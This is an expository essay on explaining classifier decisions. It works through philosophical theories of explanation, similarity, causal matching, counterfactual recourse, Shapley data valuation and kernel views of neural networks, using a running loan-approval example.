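Philosophers developed these theories for things like salt, infections and billiard balls, and they disagree about whether the theories also apply to computations. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that they do. Their example is a neural network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue and that agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time in clinical use. In Hempel's model for deterministic laws, an explanation deduces the event from laws and particular facts. Erasmus and colleagues treat the network's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, as the laws, and the values in the image as the facts. The result would be a list of millions of numbers. They accept that nobody could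 take it in, but argue that it would still be an explanation, because a deduction remains valid however many premises it has.

Páez disagrees, because a list of weights describes one particular network and so lacks the generality of a law. He doesn't think Hempel's statistical model helps either, because a network's record of being right gives people a reason to believe its answer without showing how it arrived at that answer. He also rejects the version based on Salmon's causal processes. The signals that pass between artificial neurons are numbers, so he thinks describing them as causal is only an analogy. The electronics involve real causes, but nobody could usefully connect them with the network's calculations.

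Another of his objections seems weaker. Páez argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many settings would predict equally well. That makes it hard to work out the weights from the network's behaviour, but the owner of a trained network can look them up.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a good test case for this dispute because it has no hidden layers. With six loans on file, the table of distances and the voting rule are enough to deduce the output, and it's hard to deny that they explain it. With a million loans the deduction is just as valid, but Páez's complaint about generality becomes more serious, since nearly all the premises are facts about individual borrowers. Páez suggests that a counterfactual theory such as Woodward's would suit neural networks better than the four theories Erasmus and colleagues chose, because it doesn't depend on physical laws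 or mechanisms. It seems to suit stored loans too, since one can change a label in the file and see whether the output changes.

Erasmus and colleagues think Woodward's account may help with some questions about AI, but they object that it makes explanation depend partly on how deep or satisfying the answer is. Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and ask whether people understand a system well enough to use it successfully. Others are more optimistic about explaining networks causally. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should look for the mechanisms by which a trained system works as a whole. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract.

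### A dog's ears and muzzle

Dowek's preferred answer for the cats and dogs was an analysis of the ears or the muzzle, but these features don't make an animal a dog. It is a dog because its parents were dogs, which is also why its ears and muzzle grew the way they did. A cat surgically given a dog's muzzle would not be a dog, although a classifier might well label its picture "dog".

Hempel's theory of explanation has the same problem with flagpoles. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Both calculations use the same laws of optics, but only the first explains its result, because the pole causes the shadow. The second still gives an excellent reason to believe that the pole has that height.

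An analysis of the ears is like the second calculation, or like a field guide to birds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses field guides as an example of accurate description that explains nothing of interest to biologists. Field guides are still useful because a birdwatcher can check each mark they describe. The average distance to a million pictures is also a reason to believe that a picture shows a dog, and it may be more reliable than a description of the ears. But a person can't tell from the average distance whether the dog or the sofa behind it determined the result.

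A reason that refers to features can therefore be useful without being causal. For the dog, it matters little whether the reason is causal, since nobody is trying to change what the animal is. But a refused applicant may try to reduce their debt, and then it matters a great deal whether debt causes default or is only a sign of something else that does.

### Similar in what respect?

Calling two cases similar gives no information until somebody says in what respect. Plato's *Protagoras* already contains an objection to calling things alike because they share some small point. In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman went further, calling similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in a passage reproduced on the blog Evolving Thoughts. One of his examples is luggage at an airport. A spectator may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers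 about their destination, so each would judge different bags to be similar.

The change of units that turned the refused loan into an approved one works the same way. Once a difference in income weighed ten times as much, "similar" meant little more than "similar in income", and the nearest case was F, who has the same income as the applicant and half the debt.

In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a more extreme result, the ugly duckling theorem. It counts every possible group of objects as a property that the group's members share. With two swans and a duckling, the swans share two groups, their own pair and the group of all three birds. Each swan also shares two groups with the duckling, their own pair and the group of all three. By this count the duckling is as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other. Any two of n objects share 2ⁿ⁻² groups, so each pair in the file of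 six loans has 16 properties in common, whether or not the borrowers' incomes are close.

The theorem depends on counting every group equally, which nobody does in practice, but it shows that judging similarity requires first choosing which properties matter. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin made the same point about everyday categories in 1985. Plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, and less than 10,001 kilograms, and neither can hear well, so a list of their shared properties could go on forever. Murphy and Medin argued that people's theories about the world determine which properties they compare. They also thought that people sometimes classify by explanation instead of by resemblance. If a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, others may conclude that the guest is drunk, though probably none of them had thought of this behavior as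 typical of drunk people.

Goodman's verdict was probably too harsh, because similarity can be precise once someone has fixed the relevant properties and their weights. The psychologist Amos Tversky did this in 1977 with a formula that adds up the features two things share and subtracts those distinctive to each. The formula can account for people's tendency to judge North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea, which an ordinary distance cannot do because it is the same in both directions.

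A classifier's distance formula determines which features count towards similarity. Someone sets this formula, or a training process adjusts it until the predictions improve. Such training favours features that are statistically relevant in Salmon's sense, meaning that they change the probability of the outcome. It does not give more weight to causes than to symptoms that predict equally well.

### Neighbours who differ in one thing

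Past cases can support causal claims if one compares them in the right way. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) discusses the philosopher Alex John London's argument that algorithms, like medicine, can do without explanations of how they work, since doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman replies that a doctor could still explain the choice of treatment, for example by saying that it had worked for patients with similar symptoms.

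This is a good reason based on resemblance. But "it worked" means that patients did better with the drug than they would have without it. To know this, a doctor also needs to know how similar patients did without the drug. The bank makes no such comparison when it counts the defaults among an applicant's neighbours.

Economists and medical researchers make the comparison with a method called matching. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower doesn't, raises the share of a loan that the borrower repays. The bank has records of six other loans, with income and debt again in thousands of euros.

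| Borrower | Income | Debt | Guarantor? | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 24 | 12 | yes | 80% |
| Q | 28 | 14 | yes | 60% |
| R | 25 | 12 | no | 60% |
| S | 28 | 13 | no | 50% |
| T | 40 | 5 | no | 100% |
| U | 45 | 6 | no | 100% |

Borrowers with a guarantor repaid 70% on average, and those without one repaid 77.5%. Guarantors appear to do harm because the second group includes T and U, who are much better off than the others, and the bank didn't ask them for a guarantor. Matching compares each borrower with the nearest borrower from the other group. P's nearest neighbour without a guarantor is R, and Q's is S. P repaid 20 percentage points more than R, and Q repaid 10 points more than S. The estimated effect on the people who had a guarantor is the average of these differences, a gain of 15 points.

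In general, let Yᵢ(1) be the share that borrower i would repay with a guarantor and Yᵢ(0) the share without one. The records contain only one of the two for each person. The matching estimator fills in the other with the average result of the m nearest borrowers in the opposite group (here m = 1). With N borrowers, the estimated average effect is

(1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

where Σ means adding up over all the borrowers. To estimate the effect only on those who had a guarantor, one averages over them alone, as in the calculation for P and Q.

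The estimate is causal only if two assumptions hold. The first, no unmeasured confounding, is that among people with the same recorded features, having a guarantor is unrelated to how much they would have repaid with or without one. If most guarantors are rich parents who would have helped anyway, the 15 points may reflect the parents' money and not the guarantee. No calculation on the six records can confirm this assumption, which takes the place of Woodward's requirement that an intervention have no correlation with other causes of the outcome.

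The other assumption is overlap, which means that people with any given set of features must have some chance of being in either group. T and U violate this assumption. Q is the nearest borrower with a guarantor to both, at distances of 15 and about 19, so the estimator uses Q's 60% as the amount T and U would have repaid with a guarantor, giving each a loss of 40 points. The average over all six borrowers is then a loss of about 3 points, because the estimator compared T and U with a borrower who has almost nothing in common with them.

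Even when both assumptions hold, the nearest match is rarely exact. S owed a little less than Q, and part of the difference between them may come from that. Alberto Abadie and Guido Imbens showed in 2006 that the resulting bias can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of cases and d is the number of continuous features. The random error shrinks as N^(−1/2), so quadrupling the number of cases halves it. With ten continuous features, halving the bias can take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many cases. Abadie and Imbens later developed a correction that uses regression to estimate how much the remaining differences in features matter.

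A k-NN classifier and a matching estimator can use the same distance formula and dataset. The classifier counts how often an outcome occurs among similar people. The matching estimator compares similar people who differ in one specified way, and it requires an assumption about why they differ.

### The nearest change and a useful one

An applicant refused by a bank may care more about what to do next than about why the bank refused. For this purpose, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommended counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to a person's features that would have led to a different decision. Páez notes that they wanted these explanations to help people act as well as understand. Buijsman points out that the smallest change depends on the chosen distance function, though the bank can make that choice public. Measuring the features in different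 units could therefore change the advice an applicant gets.

Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera found a further problem, which remains even if everyone agrees on the distance. In one of their examples, a woman earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. The lender adds her salary to five times her savings and requires a total of $225,000, but she reaches only $200,000. If she can change just one figure, she needs either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if her savings rise by 30 cents for every extra dollar of salary, a salary of $85,000 would bring her savings to $28,000 and her total to $225,000. The counterfactual explanation puts the raise she needs at $25,000, when $10,000 would be enough, because it assumes her savings would stay the same.

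Ignoring such effects can also make advice fail. The applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 would get the loan if the debt fell to 7 and nothing else changed. But suppose the applicant sells a car to pay off 3,000 euros of the debt, can no longer get to work, and takes a job nearby that pays 25. The three nearest cases are then F, D and B, and the bank refuses again.

Karimi and colleagues therefore propose looking for the easiest set of actions that leads to a better decision, after accounting for how those actions affect other features. This requires equations for how the features influence one another, which a file of past loans doesn't contain. In later work with Julius von Kügelgen, they showed that without the true equations, nobody can guarantee that the recommended actions will succeed. Success here only means getting the loan. Moving 3,000 euros of debt into a relative's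 name might change the classifier's decision, but if the applicant still has to repay the relative, the risk of default may be no lower.

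## How much of a decision can be credited to one training example?

The bank's decision can change if the applicant's figures change or if the bank changes its file of past loans. Dowek sees a "bit of explanation" in each piece of data, but he leaves the phrase as a metaphor. If such a bit can be measured at all, its size is presumably how much the output depends on that piece of data. The obvious experiment is to remove one piece and see how the output changes.

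### Taking borrowers out of the file

The stored cases, in order of distance from the applicant, are B, A, C, D, E and F. B, A and D defaulted. With k = 3, B and A outvote C, so the bank refuses. Deleting B makes A, C and D the three nearest cases, but the vote is still 2 to 1 and the bank still refuses. Deleting A has the same effect. Deleting C makes the vote 3 to 0, and deleting D, E or F does not change the three nearest cases.

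Lawyers often use a "but-for" test for causes, asking whether the damage would have happened but for what the defendant did. By this test, none of the six records caused the refusal, although the bank had no other basis for it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are present and the result would still have happened if any one of them had been absent. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. The votes clearly elected the candidate, even though no single vote made a difference.

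Deleting two records can change the decision. Without A and B, the nearest three are C, D and E, and the bank lends. Deleting A and D, or B and D, also makes the bank lend, but deleting any other pair does not. So D affects the decision even though it is not among the original three neighbours and has no vote. As long as C, E and F stay on file, the bank refuses if at least two of A, B and D are also on file, and otherwise lends.

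Changing an example's label can affect a decision differently from deleting the example. Relabelling B alone is enough to get the applicant the loan, because B remains among the three nearest examples, whereas deleting B lets D take its place. We therefore cannot say how much the refusal depends on B without specifying how B's record is changed.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern solve the election puzzle by counting the fewest other things that would have to change before the result depended on the one in question. If that number is N, the degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). Something that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the winner, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1.

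Under deletion, A becomes critical once either B or D is deleted. That takes one other change, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and the same is true of B and D. Under relabelling, A and B each have a degree of 1, and D has a degree of 0 because its label makes no difference while three closer cases are in the dataset.

When an odd number k of neighbours vote unanimously, changing one neighbour's label can change the decision only after (k − 1)/2 of the other labels have changed. Each neighbour's degree of responsibility is therefore 2/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for three neighbours and 1/51 for 101.

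D's degree is debatable. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0. D resembles Billy because it would have voted if A or B had been missing, so D's degree can also be 0 in a model of the file that records which examples actually vote.

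The NESS test, developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright, handles overdetermination without using degrees of responsibility. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Any six votes are sufficient to win the election, but no five of them would be, so each of the eleven votes counts as a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the test with Halpern's own approach.

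Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the credit for a decision. The three degrees of 1/2 in the loan file add up to 1.5, and the degrees of 101 unanimous voters add up to almost 2. Dividing credit into shares of a whole requires a different measure.

### Dividing up the vote

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a method that economists now use as a standard way to divide what a group has earned together. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) applies it to training data, with the aim of dividing money among the people who supply the data. The motivating example is a clinical trial at Stanford Hospital in which patients upload encrypted medical records, a buyer trains a model on them, and the patients receive the payment.

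The method uses a number v(S) to measure the result that each subset S of the data produces. For the refused applicant, v(S) is the number of "default" votes among the nearest three cases in S, divided by three. The full file has a value of 2/3, and an empty file has a value of 0. As the six cases are added to an empty file one at a time, each is credited with the resulting change in v. A case's Shapley value is its average credit over all 720 possible orders.

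D, for instance, adds a "default" vote when it arrives unless B, A and C are all there already. Each of these four is equally likely to arrive last, so D adds a vote in three quarters of the orders. D may displace E or F, but neither of those votes is for "default". A vote is worth 1/3, so D's share is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. C never adds a "default" vote, but it displaces D's if B, A and D are there first. This happens in a quarter of the orders, so C's share is −1/4 × 1/3 = −1/12.

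With a million cases nobody could go through every order. Jia and colleagues found a shortcut for k-NN. Number the cases from nearest to farthest, 1 to n, and let yᵢ be 1 if case i has the label in question and 0 if it doesn't. Then, provided n is at least k,

sₙ = yₙ/n

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + (yᵢ − yᵢ₊₁)/k × min(k, i)/i

The calculation starts with the farthest case and works inwards. F gets 0, and so does E, because it has the same label as F. D gets 0 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, C gets 1/4 − 1/3 = −1/12, and A gets −1/12 + 1/3 = 1/4. B also gets 1/4, because it has the same label as A. The six shares add up to 2/3, the value of the full file.

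The fraction min(k, i)/i is the chance that case i arrives before k closer cases fill all the places. This chance shrinks for distant cases, and beyond the k-th neighbour, case i's share must lie between −1/i and 1/i.

Most of the shortcut's computing time goes to sorting the training examples by distance. According to *Data Valuation with Nearest Neighbor Explainers*, a guide to the shapiq software package, which does these calculations, a laptop needs about 0.18 seconds to divide the credit for one prediction among 100,000 training examples. If nearer neighbours' votes count for more, the calculation is much slower, taking about 2.5 seconds for 200 examples. Research on weighted votes continues, for instance in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026), which covers models that predict a number instead of a label.

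Shapley shares can also help find labeling errors. Another demonstration in shapiq's guide swaps the labels of 7 of 75 training examples, then averages each example's share in the correct label over a set of test cases. Six of the seven mislabeled examples have a negative average, and none of the other 68 do.

Shapley's method is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, cases that always make the same difference get the same share, a case that never makes a difference gets nothing, and adding the shares for two measures of value gives the shares for their sum. But it doesn't determine which measure of value to use. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, object that Jia and colleagues divide by k even when fewer than k cases are present. Wang and Jia instead divide by the number of votes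 cast, and give an empty file the value of a random guess, which is 1/2 with two labels. One could also ignore the size of the majority and set v to 1 if at least two votes are for "default", and to 0 otherwise. The table shows how each choice affects the six borrowers' shares.

| Stored case | Responsibility if deleted | Responsibility if relabelled | Share of the vote | Share of the vote (Wang and Jia) | Share of the decision |
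|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (defaulted) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A (defaulted) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| C (repaid) | 0 | 0 | −1/12 | −1/4 | 0 |
| D (defaulted) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| E (repaid) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| F (repaid) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| Sum | 3/2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |

E and F each get zero credit under one rule and −1/6 under another. The rules differ only in how they treat files with fewer than three loans. Wang and Jia's version is better at finding mislabelled data on most of the datasets they tried. That is a good reason to use it for finding errors, but it doesn't show that F counted against the refusal.

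### What happens as the file grows

Stone's theorem requires k to grow without limit. Each neighbour's vote counts for 1/k of the decision, so each vote eventually becomes negligible. With k near the square root of the number of cases, a vote counts for about 1% in a file of 10,000 and about 0.1% in a file of a million. A bank could keep k = 1 and always name the one borrower who decided the outcome, but it would lose the benefit of averaging.

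A small vote can still decide a close result. Suppose k = 1,001 and each neighbour has a 50% chance of having defaulted, independently of the rest. There is about a 2.5% chance that the other 1,000 votes split evenly, so that one particular neighbour decides the result. If each neighbour's chance of having defaulted is 60% instead, the chance of an even split drops to less than one in ten billion.

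In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) study the effect of one example on learning algorithms in general. They call an algorithm stable if the effect of removing one of its n training examples shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Stability keeps a model's error on its training data close to its error on new cases.

For k-NN, the probability that deleting one stored case changes the label of a random new case is at most k/n. The deletion can change the label only if the deleted case was among the k nearest, and each of the n cases is equally likely to be among them. With a million cases and k = 1,000, this bound is one in a thousand. In 1979, Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner proved a sharper bound, (4/n) × √(k/2π), which is about one in 20,000 for the same n and k.

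These bounds are averages over possible files and new cases. A classifier that returns only a label has no comparable worst-case limit, because a label can't change by a small amount. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove worst-case bounds for methods that calculate a score and penalise complicated rules. For one version of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates the labels with a boundary, removing an example changes any score by at most κ²/(2λn), where κ² is the largest similarity the method's formula can give between a case and itself, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, that limit is 0.005. The label depends on whether the score is above or below zero, so removing one example can only change the label of a case whose score was already within 0.005 of zero.

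Differential privacy imposes a limit of this kind on purpose, to protect the people in the data. It usually works by adding random noise during training or to the answers. If two datasets S and S′ differ in one person's record, the probabilities of any output must satisfy

P(output from S) ≤ e^ε × P(output from S′) + δ

and the same with S and S′ exchanged, where ε and δ are small numbers that the designer chooses. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if the bank would refuse an applicant with a probability of 50%, changing B's record could move that probability only to somewhere between about 45% and 55%. A bank with such a system could not truthfully tell anyone that B's default was the main reason for the refusal.

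But the limit applies to changing one record. For a group of records, ε is multiplied by the size of the group, so changing ten records could multiply a probability by as much as e, or about 2.7. For a hundred records the factor is over 20,000, which is too large to be a useful limit. The output can therefore depend very little on any one borrower's record and still depend almost entirely on a hundred of them together.

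### Cases with few relatives

An average over all new cases can hide the few that depend heavily on one training example. Feldman (2019) observes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that large collections of images and text contain many small subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include numerous species, seen from different angles, in flight or among leaves. A few of these combinations are common and many are rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. Even a big training set will therefore have just one example from each of many subpopulations, and a classifier may have no other way to learn their labels.

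Feldman says that a model memorises an example's label if it gives that label when the example is in the training data but is unlikely to give it otherwise. Memorising the only training picture of an uncommon species helps the model classify later pictures of that species, but memorising a freak example is useless because nothing like it will turn up again. An algorithm can't distinguish these two cases from a single example, so it has to memorise both kinds to get the useful ones.

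He also calculates how much the error rate rises when an algorithm doesn't fit training examples that are the only ones of their kind. In one example, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, whose frequencies follow Zipf's law: the second most common is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten possible labels, the best algorithm errs on about 15% of new cases, and one that doesn't fit the unique examples errs on about 7 percentage points more.

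The argument applies easily to nearest neighbours. If the members of each subpopulation are closer to one another than to anything else, then with k = 1 a single stored example determines the label of its whole subpopulation. With k = 3, that subpopulation needs a second example with the same label, because two outsiders with the other label can outvote one example. With k = 101, 51 neighbours from outside a group can outvote the group's 50 loans on file, even if all 50 were repaid. Averaging over more neighbours makes predictions more reliable for common cases but less reliable for people who have few counterparts in the data.

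Limits on memorisation, including differential privacy, similarly reduce accuracy. Feldman calculates the effect for a population with two groups, each made up of 5,000 subpopulations, using 50,000 training examples from the larger group and 10,000 from the smaller. If adding an example to the training data can raise the probability that the model predicts that example's label by no more than 0.5, the error rate rises by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller.

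These figures come from a simplified model of data, but there is also experimental support. In a large image collection, *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) found 1,462 test images whose correct classification depended strongly on at least one memorised training image, and 1,298 of them depended on only one. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory to new combinations of rare features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites further support from language data, but warns that memorisation can be harmful when many labels are wrong and that some of the theoretical settings may not carry over to more typical datasets.

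For an unusual applicant, the bank might be able to name one past borrower whose record determined its decision. That would settle which training example to credit, but it wouldn't explain why people like the applicant default.

### Do the shares add up to an explanation?

Dowek says that nobody can put the bits of explanation together. Shapley shares can be added together, and the total is guaranteed to be right, but that total is 2/3, the share of the vote that everybody knew at the start.

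The result of his own example, the average-distance rule, is even easier to divide among the borrowers. In the loan file, the borrowers who repaid are on average 1.63 further from the applicant than those who defaulted, which favours "default". Each borrower contributes a third of their distance from the applicant to this difference, counted towards "default" if they repaid and against it if they defaulted. F contributes most to the refusal, 1.67, because F repaid and was very unlike the applicant. B, the defaulter most like the applicant, contributes −0.47. The six contributions add up to the correct total, but anyone who read them as six separate reasons would conclude that B's default counted in the applicant's favour.

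Shares also leave out how the cases work together. Three banks might each refuse an applicant because of the same three old defaults, where any one default would have been enough for the first bank, the second required two, and the third required all three. By symmetry, each default gets a third of the credit at every bank. Yet to overturn the refusal by finding mistakes in the records, the applicant would have to discredit all three defaults at the first bank, two at the second and only one at the third. For the file of six loans, the rule that the bank refuses if at least two of A, B and D are on file is more useful than any column of the table.

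The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. Suppose A's and B's records belong to the same branch, which must supply or withhold them together. Out of a total vote share of 2/3, the two records get 1/2 if their shares are calculated separately and added, but 5/9 if they are treated as one contributor. Jia and colleagues treat sellers with several records as a separate problem, with its own algorithm. This is reasonable for payments, because the parties can agree in advance on who the sellers are, but a person asking for the reasons behind a decision has no such agreement to refer to.

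Shares of credit can still point towards an explanation if someone finds a description that fits the cases with the largest shares. Suppose a thousand neighbours vote on an application, and most of the credit for the refusal goes to people who worked for a factory that later closed. The bank would have a short, general statement to check, and an applicant who works elsewhere would have grounds to object. But someone has to think of that description, because no formula for dividing credit produces it, and the bank can test it only if its file records where people worked.

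## Do neural networks also decide by resemblance to their training data?

Researchers have proved that one can rewrite a trained neural network's output as a weighted sum over its training examples. A bank could still delete its loan records after training a network and go on using it, so Dowek's worry about bits of explanation scattered over the data may seem not to apply. But if networks are really similarity-based classifiers, the worry extends to most of modern AI.

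### A sum over loans in the last layer

In a typical neural network classifier, the earlier layers turn a case into a list of learned features, called its embedding. For each label, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score.

The theorem of Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, concerns the last layer. Training tries to make the loss, a measure of the network's errors, as small as possible. Suppose that it also penalises large weights in the last layer by adding λ times the sum of their squares, and that it continues until the slope of the total is zero. Let fᵢ be the features of training example i, and f those of the new case. Then, with n training examples,

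score = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · f)

αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × (slope of the loss on example i as its score rises)

The product fᵢ · f multiplies matching features and adds the results, so it measures similarity. The formula holds because, when training ends, the effect of the data on the last layer's weights exactly balances the effect of the penalty, so those weights must be a weighted sum of the training examples' features. Multiplying that sum by f gives the formula.

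Suppose a network trained on the file of six loans has learned to reduce each loan to one feature, income minus twice the debt minus 12, which is negative for the three defaulters. The target scores are 1 for repaid loans and −1 for defaults, and the loss is half the squared error. With λ = 3.75 (chosen to give round numbers), the last layer's only weight is 1/8. The applicant's feature is −2, so the score is −0.25 and the bank refuses the loan. By the theorem, this score is the sum of contributions from the six loans.

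| Stored case | Learned feature | Target | Score | Contribution to the applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (defaulted) | −5 | −1 | −0.625 | −0.083 |
| A (defaulted) | −2 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.067 |
| C (repaid) | 5 | 1 | 0.625 | −0.083 |
| D (defaulted) | −9 | −1 | −1.125 | 0.050 |
| E (repaid) | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.067 |
| F (repaid) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A has exactly the same feature as the applicant but contributes less than C, who repaid and is 7 units away. F contributes nothing because its score is already exactly right. D defaulted, yet pushes the applicant towards repayment, because its score overshoots the target. (Overshooting can't happen with cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use, but examples with nearly certain labels still get weights near zero.)

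This network can be described correctly either by a rule that fits on a line or by a sum over the whole file. The theorem also covers a linear formula with no hidden layers, so a bank that fits one to a million loans with this penalty could write each decision as a sum of a million terms. The existence of the sum therefore doesn't show that a decision lacks a short explanation.

The sum can still help people find faults in the data. In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, a network labelled an antelope as a deer. The training pictures that counted most against "antelope" included many that showed antelopes with other animals and were labelled as the other animal. But as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, the method uses only the final layer's representation. It therefore gives a training example no credit for having shaped the features themselves.

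### Adding up the steps of training

*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) extended the idea to all the layers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The gradient of the output for a case lists, for each weight, how much that output would change if that weight rose slightly.

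Suppose a network has two weights, and the gradient of its output with respect to them is (2, 1) for a stored case and (3, −1) for a new one. The output for the stored case is 0.4 too low. With squared error and a step size of 0.1, one training step on the stored case changes the weights by 0.1 × 0.4 × (2, 1), or (0.08, 0.04). The output for the new case then rises by about 0.08 × 3 − 0.04 × 1 = 0.2. In general, the larger the dot product of two cases' gradients, the more a correction to one output moves the other in the same direction.

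Domingos adds up these effects over the whole of training:

K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here ∇y(x) is the gradient for case x, and the integral is taken along the path of the network's weights throughout training. aᵢ is an average of how strongly the loss pushed example i's output up or down, and b is the output before training. The formula resembles a kernel machine, an older kind of classifier that compares a new case with stored ones using a similarity function called a kernel. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and that knowing this makes networks much easier to interpret.

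However, Domingos acknowledges in a remark after the proof that the aᵢ and b depend on x. In an ordinary kernel machine they are constant, so a bank could publish one list of weights for its old loans and use it for every applicant. In Domingos's result, each applicant would need a new list. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence difficult to interpret.

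The objection seems to deserve more than a remark, because if the weights may vary with x, the form of the equation rules out almost nothing. One could give the first training example the weight (y(x) − b)/K(x, x₁) and all the others zero, and the equation would hold for any function wherever K(x, x₁) isn't zero. Whatever the theorem adds must therefore come from the particular weights that training produces. Courtois and colleagues prefer a more modest reading, in which the change in the output at each moment of training is exactly a kernel machine. The finished network is then the accumulated result of many kernel machines, each with its own measure of similarity.

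Domingos's equation is also exact only for infinitely small training steps. Courtois and colleagues' version for real steps has an error term that grows with the sum of the squared step sizes. Bell, Geyer and colleagues removed this error in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023). Within each step they hold the training examples' gradients fixed, as real training does, but let the new case's gradient vary as the weights move from their old values to their new ones. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, the steps then combine into a single kernel machine whose weights no longer depend on the new case. This requires the untrained network to give the same output for every case, so Bell and colleagues initially set the last layer's weights to zero.

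That answers the objection, but the exact kernel treats training examples differently from new cases, and computing it requires a record of the network's weights at every training step. Bell and colleagues also found high confidence in regions far from any training data. The kernel depends on where two cases lie as well as how far apart they are, so a large value of K doesn't mean that the cases are close in the ordinary sense.

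### Networks that end in a vote

Some researchers have deliberately designed systems that fit the nearest-neighbour description. In 1999 Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed using the activity of a network's hidden units as features for a nearest-neighbour search, to show people which training examples the network processed similarly to a given case.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search the training data for a picture's neighbours at every layer of the network (*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*). If the neighbours are pandas in the early layers and school buses in the later ones, something has probably gone wrong, perhaps because somebody altered the picture to fool the network. The labels of all these neighbours determine a "credibility" score, which measures how well the training data support the prediction. For distorted pictures, or pictures of things absent from the training data, the average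 credibility was below 10%, whereas an ordinary network's confidence was 20% to 50%.

Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, replace a neural network's usual final step with a vote by all the training examples. Each vote has the weight e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the example's embedding and the new input's. An example at distance 1 counts 0.37, and one at distance 2 only 0.018. The network learns its embeddings using this vote. Its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of an ordinary network's on eight of nine datasets and 1.4 points lower on the ninth. On one of the nine, a set of 626,000 Lending Club loans, accuracy was 95.5% against 95.6%. For those loans, the ten nearest examples alone gave the same label as the full vote 99% of the time. For questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, that figure was 85%, and using a hundred examples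 raised it only to 89%.

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, kept the trained network unchanged and fed its embeddings to a simple classifier. They tried k-NN, a decision tree (which sorts cases into groups, or leaves, by a series of yes-or-no tests) and L-means, which assigns a case to the nearest of two or three large clusters. The tasks were to detect toxic statements and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives the results for three language models and the number of training examples behind each decision.

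| Classifier on top | Change in accuracy | Examples needed for a complete explanation |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | −0.77% to +0.96% | 5 |
| Decision tree | −0.92% to +0.32% | a whole leaf, at least 20 |
| L-means | −2.82% to −0.12% | a whole cluster |

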